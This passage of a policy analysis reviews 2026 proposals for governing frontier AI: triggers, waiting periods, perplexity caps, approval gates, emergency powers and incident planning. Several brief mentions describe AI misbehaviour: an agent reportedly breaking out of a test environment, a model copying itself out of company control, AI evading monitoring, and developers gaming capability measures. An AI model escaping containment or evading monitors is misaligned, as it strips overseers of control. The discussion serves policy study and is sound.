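The administration's critics object most to the secrecy. In August, Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argued that officials were deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them, without a law from Congress. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped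 companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner's think tank, which leans left and strongly opposes Trump, conceded in an August article that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objected that outsiders could not tell whether the action was legitimate. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate attempt to label it a supply-chain risk, so the choice of target looked suspicious whether or not it was fair.

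Unequal treatment is harder to establish. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, but two weeks later it restricted GPT-5.6. The second restriction counts against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using. The think tank CEPA notes that both the American and British governments had reviewed Anthropic's model before release. Published criteria would have shown whether the difference came from the models or from the companies' relations with the White House.

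The letter also did not say how Anthropic could get the restriction lifted. The company had to negotiate, and customers could not know whether to wait or switch. War on the Rocks, a national security site, warns that every unpredictable pause pushes businesses and governments towards Chinese models. The RUSI article describes the same risk among American allies, who learned that Washington could cut off a model overnight. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but under a published law.

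Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted much of this on 26 May, when the executive order seemed dead. They warned that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise, and called that "a recipe for overreach". The export controls followed 17 days later, when the order had been issued but its framework was still two months away.

### Would a written trigger have done better?

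If Congress had passed a law in 2025 holding back any model that could hack better than almost all human experts, Mythos 5 would probably have triggered it, since Anthropic describes the model in roughly those terms. Officials would have known in advance which law to use. But Fable runs on the same underlying model, so they would still have had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for the public, which is what the government and Anthropic disagreed about in June.

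A trigger based on safeguards could also have been too broad. A law requiring companies to withdraw any model whose safeguards had been bypassed would have removed Fable, and perhaps most other leading models, since Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make safeguards that resist every bypass. A better rule might have depended on how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale to measure this only after the controls took effect.

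The standing laws don't provide a comparison either. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were in force in June, but the Commission could not fine a developer under them until August. California had no power to stop the release. The 19 days would look the same whether the withdrawal prevented a serious attack or there was never going to be one, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable had stayed online.

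## Proposals and exercises: committing in advance to a response nobody can fully specify

American officials improvised over Fable in June 2026. A government that wants to avoid doing the same has to write part of its response before it knows what the danger will be. Legislators cannot list an ability nobody has thought of, but they can tie a response to something they can describe, such as the harm AI does or how fast it improves, or give someone the power to act on whatever turns up.

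### Laws that switch on by effect

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal, Skladany suggests passing several sets of rules now, with later events determining which take effect. If job losses mount, one set would start automatically, with measures such as extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If AI creates jobs, another set would bring better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies. Some rules would work on a sliding scale, so taxes on the wealthy would rise as inequality grew.

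A law of this kind doesn't have to describe the ability that causes the harm. For example, a law that required banks to tighten identity checks once losses from impersonation passed a set level would cover the voice-imitating model in the hypothetical case at the start, even if its drafters had never imagined such a model. Companies would also know in advance how the rules would change, which Skladany sees as a gain in stability.

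The weakness is that people suffer the harm before it appears in the statistics. If losses from a new kind of fraud double every month and official figures appear three months late, actual losses will be eight times the legal limit by the time the figures reach it. The figures may not show the cause either. Unemployment rises in any recession, so a banking crisis could set off a law about AI. That matters much more if the response is to restrict AI than if it is to pay benefits, because people who lose their jobs need help whatever the reason.

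If the effect is a catastrophe, a response that waits for it comes too late. Skladany suggests that legislators instead consider bans that start when AI reaches a milestone, for example a ban on connecting AI models to robots that make new biological agents. Such a law would again have to specify the ability that triggers it. But Skladany argues that it would improve on companies' if-then commitments, which do not cover every developer, carry no penalties and let managers decide what is sufficient.

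### A letter asking for brakes

Legislators can also describe the speed of progress without knowing which abilities it will bring. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about it. The letter had 1,134 signatures at release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later rose to 1,171. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki.

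*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

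They asked for brakes without specifying when to use them, so people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive could all sign, much as they can all support an if-then commitment. The drawback was that the letter contained no trigger, deadline or design. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help people see that others also thought coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government did.

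### A waiting period

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The November sequel outlined legislation under which companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check whether the company's precautions worked as described.

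Amodei proposed a waiting period to limit the pace of AI progress. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

A fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. Suppose work on each generation of models can't start until the previous generation is available to help. If the research takes 180 days, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 240 days and cuts the pace by a quarter. If AI shortens the research to 60 days, the same wait halves the pace. Even if the research took no time, a new generation could arrive only every 60 days. An advantage over a trigger is that the rule becomes stricter without anyone having to detect a rate change.

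Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. The delay is short because, in practice, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's own estimates. The first two columns of results in the table are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

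| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. Under those assumptions, the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's would apply only to significantly better models.

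Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical point, as Häggström supposes, the waits add up to 84 days. Lifland views the experiment more favourably because it lets a company practise the technique. By contrast, Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

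The wait gives testers time to find a capability nobody forecast before the model helps build its successor. But it restricts only research, so the company could sell the model to the public on the first day unless another rule prohibited this.

Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. If a year or two is enough,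 a domestic slowdown might provide that time.

### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting how far developers go rather than how fast, by having companies agree not to go below a set perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would not need to know which new abilities lay beyond the limit. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. If the published losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.14, and a loss of 0.70 is a perplexity of 2.01.

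OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as a way to keep building AI without giving up human control. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

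Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). First, loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies can easily raise a model's loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

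Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it would assign that letter zero probability.

A developer could game the measure more subtly by making a model give a probability of one in a billion to a harmless word that accounts for one token in 200. Each appearance would add about 20 to the total error, raising the average by 0.1. At the 2026 rate of improvement, that would hide nearly eight months of progress. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and possibly retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. But they admit that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear, for instance when a company has changed the way its model splits up text.

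Their other worry is an overhang, progress that companies have made but not yet used. While the limit holds, researchers can keep finding better training methods. When someone lifts or breaks it, a company can apply all of them at once, so a rule meant to slow progress produces a level jump. A thief or a less careful rival could use the methods even sooner.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because it provides some extra time, they expect people to notice the crudest cheating, and a weak standard can be improved later. Kaplan would also track models' abilities once all their training is complete, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

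### A gate whose default is "not yet"

Under a "not yet" default, a developer has to wait until someone approves a product, whereas in most industries a company may sell one unless someone objects. An ability the law doesn't mention no longer gets through for that reason alone, but it can still get through if testers overlook it.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, automated research and loss of control. The November outline would let the government block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is so immature.

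A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than humans might act independently of human control (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher who wrote that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

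Under this bill, deadlock would prolong the pause, because development could not resume until the agency was ready, whereas deadlock ends a rule that has a sunset clause. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to want a competent regulator quickly. But a president or Congress that preferred a permanent pause could get one by leaving the agency without staff, and legislators who foresee this may refuse to vote for the bill.

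Its definition of superintelligence is another problem. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" without saying how broad, so a prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify. Narrower wording would be clearer but might miss a dangerous system with an unusual mix of abilities.

Any gate also depends on people who can run it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its main requirements, such as tests for severe risks, depend on prerequisites the framework does not state. Without good tests and enough staff, officials must either hold every model back or approve models they do not understand.

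Waiting for proof of danger before building safeguards is also risky, because they may come too late. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, warned in an early article on if-then commitments that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed a tripwire. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. But Transformer thought it was too early to write specific tripwires into law, and preferred requiring companies to keep commitments they had written themselves. California has since adopted much of that approach.

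### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief and still an adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In September, he had argued that AI companies were free to slow down on their own without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval system (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

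If approval costs $50 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion can easily afford it, but a start-up with revenue of $60 million may give up. Large companies could then support strict rules to keep competitors out. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that some researchers saw business strategy in an earlier Anthropic warning, which came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares.

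This objection is stronger against expensive licences than against a waiting period, which would mostly restrict the companies with the best models. Amodei's outline also leaves some protections against capture. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the outline would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would not shield companies from lawsuits just because they had complied.

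Liability alone is also limited, because a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it consider the full harm. The signatories of the July letter said that competition discourages slowing down voluntarily. Still, the plan has attracted few allies, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

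### An emergency power that runs out

Hart's work on contracts suggests naming someone to decide what the rules leave open. That person might abuse the power or never give it up. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to limit this risk in emergencies after terrorist attacks. The government could act at once, but the legislature would have to renew the government's emergency powers every two months, by majorities rising in steps from 60% to 80%, so that a fairly small minority could eventually end them.

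An expiry date on emergency powers does little if the person who holds the powers can also renew them. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. In the United States, a national emergency also expires, but the president can extend it for another year by publishing a notice. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents extended it every year for more than four decades.

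A similar law for AI might let an official withdraw a model for 30 days on published grounds, with any extension requiring an independent body's agreement. The 19 days without Fable would have fallen within that limit.

Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed suits a panic that fades, but a model able to design a weapon would remain dangerous, so a restriction could lapse while it was still needed. The legislature would therefore have to pass an ordinary law before the temporary power expired, and one like the US Congress might not do that in time.

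Asterisk warns against relying on the executive branch at all, because it may use its powers to punish critics or fail to use them when it should. The essay's preferred model is a bill to protect whistleblowers in AI companies. If the Department of Labor has not decided a case within 180 days, the worker can take it to a federal court, so a hostile department can delay a complaint but can't keep it from being heard. An emergency law for AI could similarly let a company ask a court to lift an order, and let independent scientists ask it to make an inactive official respond. Asterisk concedes that spreading power also slows good decisions.

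### Promises that depend on rivals

In September an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI. The company says it then paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin reports that the company uses this to argue for shared rules. A promise that takes effect only when rivals make the same promise would reduce the competitive disadvantage.

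Deciding how many rivals must join is difficult. Requiring all of them gives the most reckless company a veto, but if four out of five is enough, the fifth can gain by staying out. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, so governments would probably have to approve the arrangement. Anthropic's current promise to delay depends on evidence about its rivals that it will rarely have.

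Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of that evidence. To verify a waiting period, they would need records of which models had done which research tasks. Anthropic already tracks how much of its research is done by AI. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data for comparing perplexity. Checking that nobody has hidden a model is harder. An evaluator can confirm what a company chooses to show, but needs records of all its computing to rule out a secret training run. Countries would face the same problem on a larger scale, and would have to track advanced chips and inspect how their owners use them.

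### Planning for prevention to fail

All of these mechanisms are mainly meant to prevent harm. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies and governments should also plan together for when prevention fails. Even if safeguards stop each dangerous attempt with a probability of 99%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Mengesha thinks extra effort would now achieve more if it went into preparing for failures, but does not want less prevention.

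Company frameworks have few triggers for dangers that cross categories. Mengesha's examples include a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. In either case, the company, its cloud provider and the government might first discuss their plans during the crisis.

Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry. An authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of vital services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for conflicts between plans, such as a power company planning to disconnect an AI system that the system's developer was counting on to find the fault. Organisations could also post a bond, which they would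 lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

Although the registry cannot list a scenario that nobody has imagined, many useful responses, such as reaching the right engineer at night or cutting off a model's access to the internet, are the same whatever the cause. A bigger obstacle is that companies want to stay flexible under competitive pressure, so Mengesha expects them to resist written triggers. Mengesha also warns that too many false alarms would create pressure to relax the standards.

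### What exercises have shown

Exercises let people practise such plans. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first tabletop exercise on AI, in which more than 50 experts from government and industry worked through a cyberattack on an AI system. It held a second exercise that September. The exercises helped to produce a usable guide, published in January 2025, to sharing information voluntarily during such incidents. But the scenario was a fairly ordinary kind of attack, with no jump in AI capability.

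RAND has run a stranger exercise, in which players acting as the president's senior security advisers faced damaging cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign government, terrorists or an AI system out of human control was responsible. Much of their difficulty was in identifying the attacker, because the sensible response to a hostile state differs greatly from the response to runaway software. This is a reason to draw up a list of possible responses, including some that officials can use before they know the cause.

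The longest-running series is *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players lead rival governments and AI companies through years of technical progress. In a 2024 article, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and their colleagues drew on 43 games played over four years. They observed that races between the teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The evidence consists of observations by the organisers, who also wrote the rules. Nobody has run the test that would matter most here, which is to compare similar groups playing with and without a written trigger.

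Crimson Contagion, a 2019 pandemic exercise, gives some idea of how well exercises predict what people do in a real crisis. Officials from 19 US federal agencies and 12 states practiced responding to a new flu virus spreading from China. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and states struggled to get equipment. Both problems appeared again when the coronavirus arrived a few months later. The exercise was good at finding practical gaps, but they were not fixed in time. Exercises are probably a worse guide to what elected leaders and chief executives will decide, because these people seldom take part and don't risk losing votes or money when they do.

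In laboratory experiments with real money at stake, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked groups to contribute to a common fund that would prevent a simulated climate disaster. Most groups cooperated when they knew how much they had to raise, but cooperation collapsed when the required amount was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster made little difference. The sums were small and the players were not running companies. But the result suggests that a shared limit on AI is more likely to hold if it is a definite number, even an imperfect one, than if each company has to guess where the danger begins.

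### A five-line commitment and three tests

An invented law can combine most of these mechanisms. Suppose a public laboratory scores leading AI models on a broad index that normally rises by one point a month. The legislature writes:

1. If the index rises by more than 9 points in six months, an alert begins.
2. Nobody may release a new leading model, or use it for AI research, until the director of the national testing agency approves it. Testing lasts 30 days, or 90 during an alert.
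3. The director, or the deputy if the director is unavailable, may also act against any AI model that poses a serious danger, whether or not this law mentions that danger.
4. The director may order more tests, demand stronger safeguards, limit the model to vetted users or withdraw it, and must publish the reasons within a week.
5. Every alert or order ends after 90 days unless an independent panel renews it on new evidence.

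Suppose first that the pace doubles on 1 January, to two points a month. The six-month gain, which had been steady at 6 points, then rises by one point each month and passes 9 just after the end of March. This triggers the alert, which gives testers three times as long with each model. Nobody has to prove what caused the speed-up. Because the trigger is a fixed number, the faster pace does not come to be treated as normal.

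However, models from January to March still get only 30 days of testing, and companies can continue their research with older models throughout. The longer tests also create a two-month gap with no new scores if the laboratory scores only released models. The six-month gain at the first renewal will then be about 8 points, and the panel may end the alert because the longer tests have hidden the progress that triggered it. To avoid this, the laboratory has to score models as they enter testing.

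In the next test, a model passes the gate and is found after release to be very good at imitating colleagues' voices on the phone. The index has hardly moved, so there is no alert. But the third line lets the director act anyway, and the fourth provides a milder response than a ban, such as limiting voice features to vetted users. This is a clear improvement on the trigger and the capability threshold in the original example, neither of which had any effect.

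The director can act only after hearing about the problem, but none of the five lines requires a company to report incidents. A court may also take longer than 90 days to decide whether telephone fraud is a "serious danger". If the developer has published the model's weights, withdrawing it will not remove the copies that criminals have already downloaded. The useful response then is to protect the victims, for example by making banks confirm large payments through a second channel. The menu doesn't include this because its drafters were thinking only about what to do to a model.

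For the false alarm, suppose someone leaks the answers to one of the laboratory's tests. Scores rise by an extra 4 points, the six-month gain reaches 10, and an alert begins although progress is normal. The laboratory discovers the leak two weeks later, but nobody can end the alert early, so a harmless model that should have waited 30 days waits 90. If each day of delay costs its developer $5 million, the mistake costs $300 million. The alert then expires on schedule, but only because the panel must look at new evidence before renewing it. The false gain stays in the six-month figure, so a panel that checked only that figure would renew the alert.

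Letting the panel cancel an alert as soon as someone finds an error would save most of that money, but it would also give developers a reason to claim an error every time, including after the genuine doubling in January. The legislature could instead require two independent measures to agree before an alert begins, which would have prevented this false alarm. That rule would also have missed the speed-ups of 2024 and 2026, because the capability index showed only one of them and OpenAI's loss showed only the other.
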